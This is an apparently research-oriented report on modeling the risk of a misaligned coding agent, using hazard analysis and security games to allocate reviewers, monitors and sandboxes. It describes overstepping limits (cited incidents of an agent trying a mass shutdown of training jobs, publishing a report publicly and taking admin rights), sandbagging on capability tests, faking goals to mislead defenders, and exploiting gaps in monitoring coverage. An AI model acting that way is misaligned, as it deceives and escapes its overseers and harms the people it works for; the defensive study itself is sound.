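The list of scenarios is probably incomplete. A language model helped generate about 250 of them, the researchers checked them, and a separate instance of the model sorted them into roughly 30 types. Carlucci and colleagues present these as candidates and expect that other analysts would draw a different control map from the same documents.

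### Safeguards that weaken through routine use

A company's safeguards can start out well matched and stop being so without anyone making an obvious mistake. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is designed to find such cases. The analyst describes what each activity needs, what it produces and what regulates it, then traces how normal variation in several activities could combine.

Carlucci and colleagues model four main activities: assigning work to the agent, writing code, accepting changes into the codebase, and monitoring. The company's policies shape all four. Over several months, staff may grant exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They may also leave review requirements unchanged while the number of code changes grows. Each decision can be reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as deadlines and too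 many alerts, so the safeguards weaken together.

This kind of drift can do more damage than you would expect from the change in any one safeguard. Suppose human review and monitoring each miss 20% of harmful changes, and their misses are independent, so 4% get past both. If drift doubles both miss rates to 40%, then 16% get past both, four times as many as before.

The mismatch can also appear suddenly when the company upgrades the model, because the agent's abilities and behavior change while the monitors are still tuned to the old model. Regular checks for gradual drift could miss this if the next check is months away.

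Carlucci and colleagues describe two further ways in which review can become less independent. First, as agents write more of the code, tests and documentation, their work, including any consistent mistakes, becomes the standard for judging later work. Second, reviewers receive the agent's explanation along with its code, so even a careful reviewer may check that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

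These patterns are plausible, but the study does not show that they occur. FRAM works best when analysts can watch people work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how the work should go. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an agent that deliberately adapted to the safeguards. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeler at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that an AI could act on any level of the system meant to control it. Hazard analysis then becomes a security problem. FRAM can help a company find where its safeguards are weakening, but the company needs a game or a similar model to estimate what an adversary could gain there.

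### The case against assigning probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues did not assign probabilities because there is no accepted list of the steps that lead to loss of control, there are no past catastrophes, and tests of models' inclinations are immature. Analysts of cyberattacks, by contrast, can use decades of records and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

Anthropic has since proposed its own breakdown, which describes eight pathways to catastrophe and splits the risk into several factors, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the company's August 2026 risk report. But Anthropic rates most of these factors in words such as "low" and "very low", and other developers may not have adopted the same pathways.

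The Hugging Face incident also became public after the study appeared, but one serious incident without catastrophic harm is not enough to estimate the rate of catastrophes. The UN panel reviewed the incident in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) and still gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

Carlucci and colleagues also object that fault trees can miss accidents in which every part works but the parts interact badly. Attack-defense trees have a similar limit, because they show which defense blocks which step but not how a delay in one safeguard weakens another.

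*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) makes this argument for engineering in general. Software rarely breaks the way a valve does. More often, it does what its designers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Before an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant, for example, deliberate features of the control software made the reaction harder for operators to control. Leveson therefore defines risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety limits, rather than by how likely its parts are to fail. She acknowledges that scientific comparisons between the newer methods and traditional ones are only beginning.

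Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their hazards, because rankings based only on public documents would look better supported than they are. They leave the ranking to developers, who have records of incidents, alerts and reviews. That is reasonable for outside researchers, but a company with a fixed budget has to rank hazards, because moving a reviewer from one target to another means judging that the second matters more.

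### The case for numbers

Six months earlier, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, had argued that quantified models could eventually cover loss of control as well as misuse. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each one into measurable parts. For an attack, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a success.
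3. Estimate these numbers for a world without AI assistance.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change at different levels of ability.
6. Combine the estimates through repeated simulation to get a range for the total risk.

Suppose ten criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is 10 × 5 × 0.04 × $1 million, or $2 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 6%, the expected damage rises to $6 million. The calculation shows where the increase comes from, which could help a defender decide whether to limit attempts or make each one harder.

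Experts supply many of the numbers. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers combine the results. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field.

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are easier to check and correct than words. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is hard to disprove. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and recorded damage does not change, analysts know to revisit the model. Numbers also allow firm limits, such as the US aviation requirement that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

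In a small test, the researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had altered. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that an experienced reviewer can recognize bad estimates in a well-studied field, but the test involved only one expert, and nobody has comparable experience of catastrophic loss of control.

The method's detailed trials all concern people using AI for cyberattacks. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), applied it to nine attack scenarios with estimates from nine cybersecurity experts. Jakub Kryś co-wrote both this study and the hazard analysis, in which he and his co-authors chose not to use numbers, so a researcher can accept quantification for cyber misuse without extending it to loss of control.

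Murray and colleagues expect the method to extend to loss of control because that also involves an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. But they concede that the third step works differently there, since a world without AI offers no baseline. They also acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favors familiar attacks, that the model probably underestimates extreme outcomes, and that it omits some links between its parts, such as safeguards that drift together.

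The argument from correction is also weakest for rare catastrophes. If a model estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, a year without one is almost no evidence for or against that estimate. A company can check narrower estimates much sooner, such as how long it takes to respond to an alert or how many planted flaws its reviewers find.

### Preparing a game model

A security game takes the attacker's motive as given, so it needs these smaller numbers more than the probability of a catastrophe. The company still has to estimate its losses, and the lack of an accepted list of pathways remains a serious problem, because a company that overlooks a pathway may leave a target out of the game.

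The detection rate should account for delay by counting only harmful actions that the company stops in time. In the earlier example of a code repository worth 4 units and training data worth 12, the best plan puts the reviewer at the training data three quarters of the time, for an expected loss of 3. Suppose that half the harmful data the reviewer catches has already gone into a training run. Under the same plan, the expected loss from an attack on the training data is then 7.5. The company should instead keep the reviewer there permanently, which lowers the expected loss only to 6. If the company held back the data under review until the reviewer finished, the original plan would again give an expected loss of 3.

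The company can carry out the plan only if someone is responsible for each safeguard. A game has one defender who chooses the coverage and keeps to it, but in a company one team may configure sandboxes, another may read alerts, and a third may decide whether to pause the model. Before counting a safeguard, the company should name the person who runs it and the person who can act on what it finds. If nobody has the authority to stop the agent, the company should give an alert-based safeguard no credit, however accurate its monitor is.

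Coverage and detection rates go out of date because of drift. If reviewers read 200 of 1,000 code changes a week, coverage is 20%. If the agents' output doubles, coverage falls to 10% without anyone changing the plan. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the time from alert to intervention, the number of changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. They suggest publishing only aggregated or redacted figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. A company could recalculate its allocation whenever these figures change noticeably or it upgrades the model.

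One of the study's eight hazards is that the agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it, which is another reason to list safeguards as targets. Suppose the company in the example overlooked its monitoring rules when it listed targets, and a harmful change to them would cause a loss of 10 units. The attacker will target them, and the company will lose 10 units instead of the 3 it expected. If the company adds the rules to the game, the reviewer should spend about 55% of the time on the training data, 45% on the rules and none on the repository, which lowers the expected loss to about 5.5 units.

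## When the defender misjudges the attacker

A company that has listed its targets and put someone in charge of each safeguard still has to make assumptions about the attacker. The company can be wrong about what the agent wants, how often it would succeed at each target, what it can see of the safeguards, and how well it chooses among its options. A plan that protects against one of these errors may not protect against another.

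### What each error costs

When the repository is worth 4 units and the training data 12, the company does best by having the reviewer guard the repository a quarter of the time, and it loses 3 units per attack on average. The table shows what happens if the company plans around a mistaken belief about the agent. The agent actually wants to do as much damage as possible, always picks the best target, and succeeds whenever that target is unguarded. In the observation row, the agent can also see where the reviewer currently is.

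| Error about | What the company believes | Reviewer's time at the repository | Loss the company expects | Actual loss | Loss under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The agent only wants to damage the repository | All | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Ability | An unguarded attack on the training data works one time in three | 1/2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Observation | The agent knows only how often the reviewer is at each target | 1/4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
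| Optimization | The agent picks a target by tossing a coin | None | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The company that misjudges the agent's ability thinks an attack on the training data would cause an average loss of 12 × 1/3 = 4 units, the same as an attack on the repository, so it splits the reviewer's time equally. The agent then attacks the training data and succeeds half the time. The company that misjudges what the agent can observe has the right plan for an attacker that can't see where the reviewer is. But this agent can, and it always attacks the unguarded target, for an average loss of 1/4 × 12 + 3/4 × 4 = 6 units. Against this agent, the reviewer should stay at the training data permanently instead of moving at random.

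Decision theorists call the difference between the last two columns *regret*, the extra loss from the chosen plan compared with the best plan for the actual facts. Regret is 9 units for the error about goals and 1 unit for the error about optimization, although other numbers could reverse that order.

In this example, overestimating the attacker does less damage than underestimating it. If the company assumes that every unguarded attack works, when only a third of unguarded attacks on the training data do, it loses 3 units when it could have lost only 2. The same plan limits the loss to 3 units whatever the agent's goals are and however badly it chooses its attacks, as long as it cannot see the reviewer.

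### Why a tiny error can be enough

These errors are large, but even a very small error can defeat a plan tailored to an attacker's goals. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who strikes one of them. Each cell lists the ranger's payoff, then the poacher's.

| | Poacher strikes area 1 | Poacher strikes area 2 |
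|---|---|---|
| Ranger patrols area 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1/3 |
| Ranger patrols area 2 | −1, 3 | 0.99, −1 |

The ranger wants to be in area 1 as often as possible when the poacher strikes there. But if the ranger spends more than three quarters of the time in area 1, the poacher will switch to area 2. The best plan is therefore to spend exactly three quarters of the time in area 1. The poacher's expected payoff is then 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 3 = 0 from area 1 and 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0 from area 2.

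The standard theory assumes that an indifferent poacher strikes area 1, which gives the ranger 0.5. If the poacher strikes area 2, the ranger gets about −0.5. If the prize in area 2 is actually 0.34 instead of the estimated 0.333, the poacher expects 0.005 there and 0 in area 1, so he always strikes area 2. A 2% error in one payoff therefore lowers the ranger's result from 0.5 to about −0.5, a drop of half the range of possible results.

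As with the steps in attack-defense trees, the size of an error matters less than whether it crosses a threshold, and this plan is exactly at one. Zero-sum games such as the company's do not have this problem, because two targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

### Leaving a margin

The ranger can avoid the problem by moving about 1.9% of the total patrol time from area 1 to area 2. The poacher then prefers area 1 by 0.1, and the ranger's payoff falls only from 0.5 to 0.4625.

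Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) turn this into a general rule in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*. The defender picks a tolerance δ and assumes that the attacker may choose any option whose expected payoff to the attacker is less than δ below that of the best one. The defender expects the attacker to choose whichever of these options is worst for the defender. A *δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium* is the plan that gives the defender the highest payoff under this assumption, together with the attacker's response. For the ranger with δ = 0.1, that plan is the one just described.

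How much the defender loses depends on how easily the defender can steer the attacker. The *inducibility gap* Δ is the largest number such that, for each of the attacker's options, some defender plan makes that option better for the attacker than every other option by at least Δ. A ranger who always patrols area 2 makes area 1 better for the poacher by 4, and a ranger who always patrols area 1 makes area 2 better by 4/3. Δ is the smaller of these, 4/3.

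If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, then

robust payoff ≥ standard payoff − δ/Δ.

In the plan the proof uses to meet the bound, the defender follows the standard plan most of the time and, for a fraction δ/Δ of the time, whichever plan makes the desired option the attacker's clear favorite. This mixture leaves a margin of at least δ, and the defender loses at most δ/Δ times the payoff range. For the ranger, δ/Δ is 0.075 and payoffs span 2 units, so the loss is at most 0.15, and the actual loss is 0.0375.

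A single tolerance can cover several kinds of error. If the ranger knows each of the poacher's payoffs to within 0.05, the poacher's best area can look at most 0.1 worse than the other, so a margin slightly above 0.1 is enough. Small mistakes the attacker makes in observing patrols or choosing a target have the same effect. The method is meant only for small errors, and the defender's payoff can drop suddenly once δ reaches Δ.

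The worst-case plan, which has the highest guaranteed payoff, is not always a good substitute for the robust plan. Gan, Han and colleagues construct a game in which both the standard plan and the worst-case plan do worse than the robust plan by a quarter of the payoff range. However, finding even a nearly optimal robust plan is NP-hard. The known exact method slows down mainly as the number of attacker options grows, so a company with only a few targets could still use it.

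### An attacker that makes mistakes

The bound also fails if no plan can make some option the attacker's favorite, because the gap is then zero or negative. Standard theory ignores such options, which can be dangerous. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, give this example, again with the defender's payoff first:

| | Attacker chooses correctly | Attacker makes a mistake |
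|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9, 1 | 100, 0.9 |
| Plan B | 1.1, 1 | −99, 0.9 |

Plan B is slightly better for the defender if the attacker never errs. But an error lowers the attacker's payoff by only 0.1 and can lower the defender's by 100. If the attacker errs more than about once in 1,000 times, Plan A gives the defender a higher average payoff.

Researchers often use the *quantal response* model to estimate how frequently an attacker errs. In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(λ*u*), where *u* is the attacker's expected payoff. A high λ means the attacker nearly always picks the best option, and λ = 0 means the attacker chooses at random. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate of λ = 7.6 from experiments with people. At that value, the attacker in the example errs 32% of the time, and the defender averages about −31 from Plan B and 32 from Plan A. Those experiments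 are weak evidence about AI agents, whose errors may follow a different pattern.

The defender can also learn from the attacker's mistakes. An imperfect attacker chooses close alternatives more often than poor ones, so its choices show how the options compare, and not only which is best. Wu and colleagues prove that if the defender has *m* possible actions and can see how often the attacker chooses each option, *m* well-chosen plans are enough to work out every payoff difference that affects the attacker's behavior. With a perfect attacker, the number of observations needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. The result assumes that the attacker doesn't fake mistakes to mislead the defender and that the defender already knows λ.

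### When several teams defend

Companies often divide safeguards among teams that care about different targets. In *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) found that earlier solutions for games with several defenders were highly sensitive to small changes in the attacker's payoffs.

Ties are the cause again, but with several defenders, no way of breaking them favors everyone. Suppose a product team guards the repository, a research team guards the training data, and the agent finds both equally attractive. Each team wants the agent to strike the other's target. Earlier work assumed that each team expects the tied attack that is worst for it, so the product team prepares for a strike on the repository and the research team for one on the training data, although only one strike will happen. If the agent's payoff from the repository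 rises by 1%, the tie disappears and the agent attacks only the repository. The research team no longer faces an attack, and both teams may want to change their plans. Some of these games have no exact equilibrium.

Mutzari and colleagues replace the attacker's all-or-nothing choice with probabilities that change smoothly with the payoffs. The attacker rarely strikes a target that is clearly worse than the best one but may strike any that is nearly as good. For example, in the quantal response model with the parameter λ set to 7.6 and two equally attractive targets, raising one payoff by 0.01 increases the chance of an attack there from 50% to about 52%, rather than to 100%.

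Suppose that, under the estimated payoffs and attack probabilities, no team can gain more than ζ by changing only its own plan. Mutzari and colleagues prove that if those estimates are off by at most η, no team can actually gain more than ζ + *b*η, where *b* is a constant for the game. Small errors therefore have small effects, but *b* will generally be larger for an attacker who reacts sharply to small differences in payoff, so the guarantee is weakest against a nearly perfect optimizer.

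They also give a fast way to find such a plan. Each team first covers the targets where an attack would hurt it most, and together the teams leave one target slightly less protected than the others, where the attacker will probably strike. A team could draw the attack elsewhere by removing its own guards, but only to targets where the team would do no better. Unlike rival organizations, a company also has the simpler option of putting one person in charge of the whole budget.

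### Ranges, regret and risk

If the company is unsure how capable its agent is, it can plan for a range of capabilities. Suppose tests suggest that a third of unguarded attacks on the training data would succeed, but the company cannot rule out any figure up to 100%. If the reviewer spends a share *p* of the time at the repository, an attack there causes an average loss of 4(1 − *p*). An attack on the training data causes an average loss of 4*p* if the estimate is right and 12*p* if every unguarded attack succeeds.

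With interval methods, the defender sets a range for each unknown number and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result. Here the worst case is that every attack works, so the company returns to *p* = 1/4 and loses 3 units per attack. If the estimate was right, it could have lost only 2. The wider the range, the more the company loses by protecting against cases that may not occur.

*Minimax regret* instead chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. For *p* between 1/4 and 1/2, the company's regret is 2 − 4*p* if the estimate is right and 12*p* − 3 if every attack works. Both equal 0.75 at *p* = 5/16. No success rate between the two extremes gives a larger regret, so with this plan the company never does more than 0.75 units worse than it could have with perfect information.

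Neither method asks how likely the bad case is. A *risk measure* does, and gives extra weight to large losses. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, published in November, studies games in which both sides care about risk as well as the average. One of the measures, the entropic one, turns a set of possible losses into a single number:

(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(θ × loss)).

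When θ is close to zero, this is almost the ordinary average. As θ grows, the result moves toward the largest loss.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that every attack works. Trusting the test result means losing 2 units with probability 80% and 6 with probability 20%, or 2.8 on average. This beats the certain loss of 3 from the interval plan. With θ = 0.2, however, the gamble counts as a loss of 3.1, so the company prefers the interval plan to trusting the test. It does better still with a plan between them, at *p* = 0.34. (Sinha's model is slightly different, because neither player knows in advance how the uncertainty will resolve, whereas an agent may know its own ability.)

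| Plan | Reviewer's time at the repository | Loss if the estimate is right | Loss if every attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | 0.50 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Entropic measure, θ = 0.2 | 0.34 | 2.64 | 4.08 |
| Minimax regret | 0.31 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Interval worst case | 0.25 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The cautious plans do worse by 0.64 to 1 unit if the estimate was right and better by about 2 to 3 units if it was badly wrong. The minimax-regret plan depends heavily on the ends of the range, so a company that sets its upper limit too low may still be unprotected. The entropic plan also requires a probability for the bad case and a value for θ, and the company may have little basis for choosing either.

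Sinha also shows that risk aversion can undermine the usual way of handling ties, because a risk-averse attacker may prefer to mix two options as a hedge. In one example, the defender gets 0.5 if an indifferent attacker mixes two actions equally. Any small change to the defender's plan makes the attacker choose one action every time, which gives the defender only 0.25, so the defender cannot bring about the favorable outcome with such a change. Under the entropic measure and a condition that rules out certain duplicate options, the attacker has a single best response to every plan, and that response changes gradually as the plan changes. This eliminates ties, but finding even an approximately optimal plan is NP-hard.

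In tests based on data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more targets, so rangers had to move their patrols. Rangers sometimes did better when they planned for the players' attitudes to risk.

### An attacker that knows it is being studied

All these methods start from an estimate of the attacker, which may come from watching how the attacker behaves. An attacker who knows this can act like a different kind of attacker so that the defender learns the wrong payoffs. Gan, Xu and colleagues call this *imitative deception*.

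The model starts from a Bayesian game, in which the defender knows how common each type of attacker is but not which one it faces. The defender commits to a menu of plans, one for each type it might identify. The attacker sees the menu, picks a type to imitate, and acts exactly as that type would, both while the defender is learning and afterward.

The poacher in the earlier table is type A. Type B poachers are equally common, and they gain 1 from a successful strike in either area and lose 1 if caught. Against type B, the ranger does best by dividing the time equally between the two areas. If a type A poacher behaves like type B, the ranger adopts this equal split. The type A poacher then strikes area 1 and averages 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = 1, compared with zero for behaving honestly. The ranger's payoff against type A falls from 0.5 to zero.

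The ranger can remove the incentive to imitate type B by changing the patrol used against that type. If the ranger spends just over half the time in area 1, a real type B poacher strikes area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by only 0.005. A type A poacher who keeps up the imitation now has to strike area 2 as well and averages −1/3, which is worse than behaving honestly. Across both types, the ranger averages 0.2475, compared with 0.25 against honest poachers and zero from the best single plan for everyone.

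Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that a menu can always do at least as well as the best single plan while giving every type a reason to be honest. But the best menu is hard to find. With *n* types, no fast method can guarantee much more than 1/*n* of the best possible result (unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt), even if the attacker has only three options. For a small, fixed number of types, a computer can find the best menu efficiently. If the defender can pick at random among several plans for each type and only considers menus that give every type a reason to be honest, the problem is easy even with many types.

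Ignoring deception can be disastrous in specially constructed games, but in simulations of randomly generated games, a defender who trusted a deceptive attacker often did nearly as well as one facing an honest attacker. The losses grew with the number of types and were larger when the two sides' interests partly conflicted than when they were unrelated or directly opposed.

An attacker who can imitate any payoffs, not just those on a list, is more powerful. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that this attacker can bring about any outcome that gives the defender at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee whatever the attacker does. The attacker can also calculate suitable fake payoffs quickly. In one version of the paper's example, the defender gets 0.9 and the attacker gets 0.1 when the attacker behaves honestly.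 By exaggerating how much it values one of its options, the attacker raises its own payoff to 1 and reduces the defender's to its maximin value of 0.

In a zero-sum game, the defender's best plan gives it the maximin payoff, so an attacker gains nothing by faking its goals if it always acts on the fake ones. It can still gain by faking them at first and then acting on its real goals. For example, if an agent seems interested only in the repository until the company moves its reviewer there, and then attacks the training data, the company loses 12 units.

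### Tests that a model may recognize

Capability tests of AI models raise a similar problem. A developer gives a model difficult tasks and uses its success rate to decide how strong the safeguards around it should be. A model that recognized the test and wanted lighter safeguards would have a reason to do badly. The theorems show what such a model could gain, but not whether any existing model behaves this way.

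A model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one it lacks. Success on a hard task is therefore good evidence of ability. A model that fails may be unable to do the task or may not have tried, so its test score is best read as a lower bound on its ability.

The defense with a menu of plans may not work against an AI model, because it relies on the attacker continuing to imitate the other type. A model could do badly in tests and then use its full ability at work. If the type A poacher can also stop imitating, they act like type B until the ranger adopts the equal split, then strike area 1 and get 1. The ranger's average across both types falls from 0.2475 to just below zero, slightly worse than with the single plan. Gan, Xu and colleagues leave this case to future work, but expect that a defender could still guarantee at least the result of the single plan.

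The company with two targets is safest if it keeps its safeguards in place even when a model does poorly on a test. If it leaves the reviewer at the repository a quarter of the time whatever the test shows, a model gains nothing by hiding its ability. But if the model really is weak, the company loses 3 units per attack instead of 2. Trusting the result gives a lower average loss only if the chance that the test badly understates the model's ability is below 25%.

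That probability should refer to models that would attack, since they cause the losses. These models also have the most reason to hide what they can do, so a company that estimates the probability from ordinary models, most of which may have nothing to hide, could set it too low.

### A safety case that rests on ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a real safety argument can depend on estimates of ability. Its first claim about misalignment is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, that abilities or inclinations could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks.

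In the report, Anthropic is less confident about safeguards when the threat most resembles the attacker in a security game. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment causing it is already known or appears only in certain contexts. If the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive, it considers mitigation "somewhat likely", although it thinks severe misalignment of that kind is very unlikely. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

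METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and involved no new tests of the models. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight, and they did not have the access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

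If an agent is rated low-risk because its ability is limited, the rating is weak evidence that the safeguards are in the right places. In the two-target example, a company that splits its reviewer's time equally loses 2 units per attack while only a third of attacks on the training data work. If its next model succeeds every time, the company loses 6 with the same plan and the same safeguards. A company that planned for a fully capable agent would lose 3 with either model.

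It is also hard to tell when a model has become more capable. The blog commentary reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had *saturated*, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public information than the October review. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

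## A worked allocation for a coding agent, and how errors change it

The game with a repository and a store of training data can be solved with one equation, but a coding agent usually has more targets, and a company can buy more than one kind of safeguard. The example below is invented, including its losses, costs and detection rates. It starts with the best plan if every number is right, then changes the numbers one at a time.

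### Targets and budget

| Target | Example of a harmful action | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Adding a harmful change to the company's codebase | 100 |
| Training jobs | Stopping or corrupting a training run | 80 |
| Credentials | Taking access rights the task does not need | 60 |
| Network access | Sending internal data outside the company | 40 |
| Evaluation records | Altering stored test results | 20 |

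The company has a total coverage of 1.5, enough to check every action at one target and half the actions at another, or to check a smaller share of actions across more targets. A check catches 80% of harmful actions at every target. The agent knows the coverage probabilities but not which actions will be checked, and it makes one attempt, at the target where the expected loss is largest.

The losses are made up, but similar actions occur. Anthropic describes three that its coding product's automated check blocked inside the company. Claude tried to run a mass shutdown that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. When it failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control. None of these actions requires a hostile motive, but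 a hostile agent could do the same damage.

### Finding the best coverage

The equalizing rule from the airport patrols sets coverage so that every protected target has the same expected loss *u*. With *k* protected targets, total coverage *m* and detection rate *d*,

*u* = (*k* − *dm*) / (sum of 1/*v* over the protected targets),

where *v* is a target's loss. Here *dm* = 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

The company doesn't know in advance how many targets to protect, so it tries each number in turn. Protecting only the first two gives *u* = 0.8/(1/100 + 1/80) = 35.56. But the credentials would then be unprotected and worth 60, so the agent would go there. Protecting the first three gives

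*u* = 1.8/(1/100 + 1/80 + 1/60) = 45.96.

The two remaining targets need no protection because they are worth less than 45.96 even without it. The three protected targets each need coverage of (1 − *u*/*v*)/0.8, which is 0.68, 0.53 and 0.29 respectively.

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) presents ORIGAMI, an algorithm developed for patrols. A computer can use it to run the same search over far more targets.

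The table compares this plan with two simpler ones. Equal coverage gives every target 0.3. Proportional coverage gives the five targets 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Target | Coverage under the best plan | Expected loss, best plan | Expected loss, equal coverage | Expected loss, proportional coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | 0.68 | 45.96 | 76.00 | 60.00 |
| Training jobs | 0.53 | 45.96 | 60.80 | 54.40 |
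| Credentials | 0.29 | 45.96 | 45.60 | 45.60 |
| Network access | 0 | 40.00 | 30.40 | 33.60 |
| Evaluation records | 0 | 20.00 | 15.20 | 18.40 |

The agent picks the largest number in each plan's column, so the company loses 45.96 under the best plan, 76 under equal coverage and 60 under proportional coverage. Both simpler plans put some coverage on network access and evaluation records, which the agent would not have attacked anyway.

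The best plan against an attacker is slightly worse against accidents. If accidents are equally likely at all five targets, the company does best by checking everything in the shared code and half the actions on training jobs. It then loses 37.6 per accident on average, compared with 39.6 under the plan above. But an attacker would respond to this allocation by taking credentials, for a loss of 60.

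Each 0.1 added to the coverage budget lowers the worst expected loss by about 2 units until total coverage reaches 1.79. At that point, network access is as attractive to the attacker as the three protected targets, so it needs coverage too, and each further 0.1 lowers the loss by only about 1.25 units.

All of this assumes that a unit of coverage takes the same effort everywhere. If the shared code is so busy that checking a given fraction of it takes twice the effort, the same budget leaves a worst expected loss of 56.95. Coverage of the shared code falls from 0.68 to 0.54, but the company still spends more than two thirds of its budget there, because the agent does not consider the effort of checking when it chooses where to attack.

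### Where to put a sandbox

Suppose the company can also sandbox one target. The sandbox halves the loss there, but building and maintaining it uses 0.3 of the coverage budget, leaving 1.2.

The shared code has the largest loss, so it looks like the natural place. The calculation gives a different answer:

| Sandboxed target | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 45.96 |
| Shared code | 41.49 |
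| Training jobs | 39.65 |
| Credentials | 46.22 |
| Network access or evaluation records | 52.09 |

With a sandbox around the training jobs, the five losses become 100, 40, 60, 40 and 20, and *dm* is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. Protecting only the shared code and the credentials would reduce the loss on each to 39, just below the loss of 40 on each of the next two targets. Those two therefore need about 0.01 of coverage each, and the common loss across all four targets is 39.65.

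A sandbox around the shared code leaves a target worth 50, which still needs some coverage, so the company has to divide its checks among three targets. If it sandboxes the training jobs instead, it can concentrate nearly all its checks on two. Sandboxing the credentials is a poor choice because they received only 0.29 of coverage, and the sandbox would use 0.3.

The best place for the sandbox depends on how much coverage the company must give up to build it. If that is less than about 0.48, the training jobs are the best place. Between 0.48 and 0.57, the shared code is better. Above 0.57, the company should not build a sandbox.

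Whether a sandbox is worth building also depends on what else the company builds. If it can afford several sandboxes at 0.3 each, putting them around the shared code and the training jobs lowers the worst expected loss to 37.85. Adding one around the credentials, which was a waste by itself, now lowers the loss to 36 because the credentials are the most valuable target left. A fourth, around network access, would raise the loss to 39.11 by leaving too little money for checks. A company should therefore compare whole packages of sandboxes, as it would with an attack-defense tree, instead of approving them one by one.

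Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing the Game to Play*, study a similar two-stage choice, in which a defender first changes what the attacker stands to gain or lose at each target and then allocates guards. Their defender has a separate budget for each stage, whereas the company here pays for both from one. They prove that the defender need not spend either budget on a target the attacker would not consider, which fits the poor results for network access and evaluation records. When the first budget is small and changes cost the same at every target, some optimal plan changes at most two targets.

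### Cheap monitoring or human review

So far, each check has had an 80% chance of catching a harmful action. Suppose those checks are human reviews, and the company could instead buy an automated monitor that has only a 50% chance but is cheap enough to run on every action.

Even if the monitor read every action, the expected loss at the shared code would be 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 50. With the limited human review, it is 45.96. In general, spending more on coverage cannot bring a target's expected loss below *v*(1 − *d*), and this limit is higher for weaker checks.

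Human review can have a lower detection rate than an automated classifier. In Anthropic's test of command approvals, the detection rate was 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier. At those rates, full human approval would leave an expected loss of 86.4 at the shared code, and the classifier would leave 11. A company has to measure both rates before deciding which control to spend its budget on.

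It can also combine them. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016), written in collaboration with the US Transportation Security Administration, models airport passenger screening this way. Each type of screening has limited capacity and its own chance of detecting each method of attack, and a passenger may go through several types. The screener commits to a random assignment of screening combinations to passenger categories, and the attacker then picks a category to pose as, a time and a method. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, but the problem is very small for a company with five targets and two safeguards.

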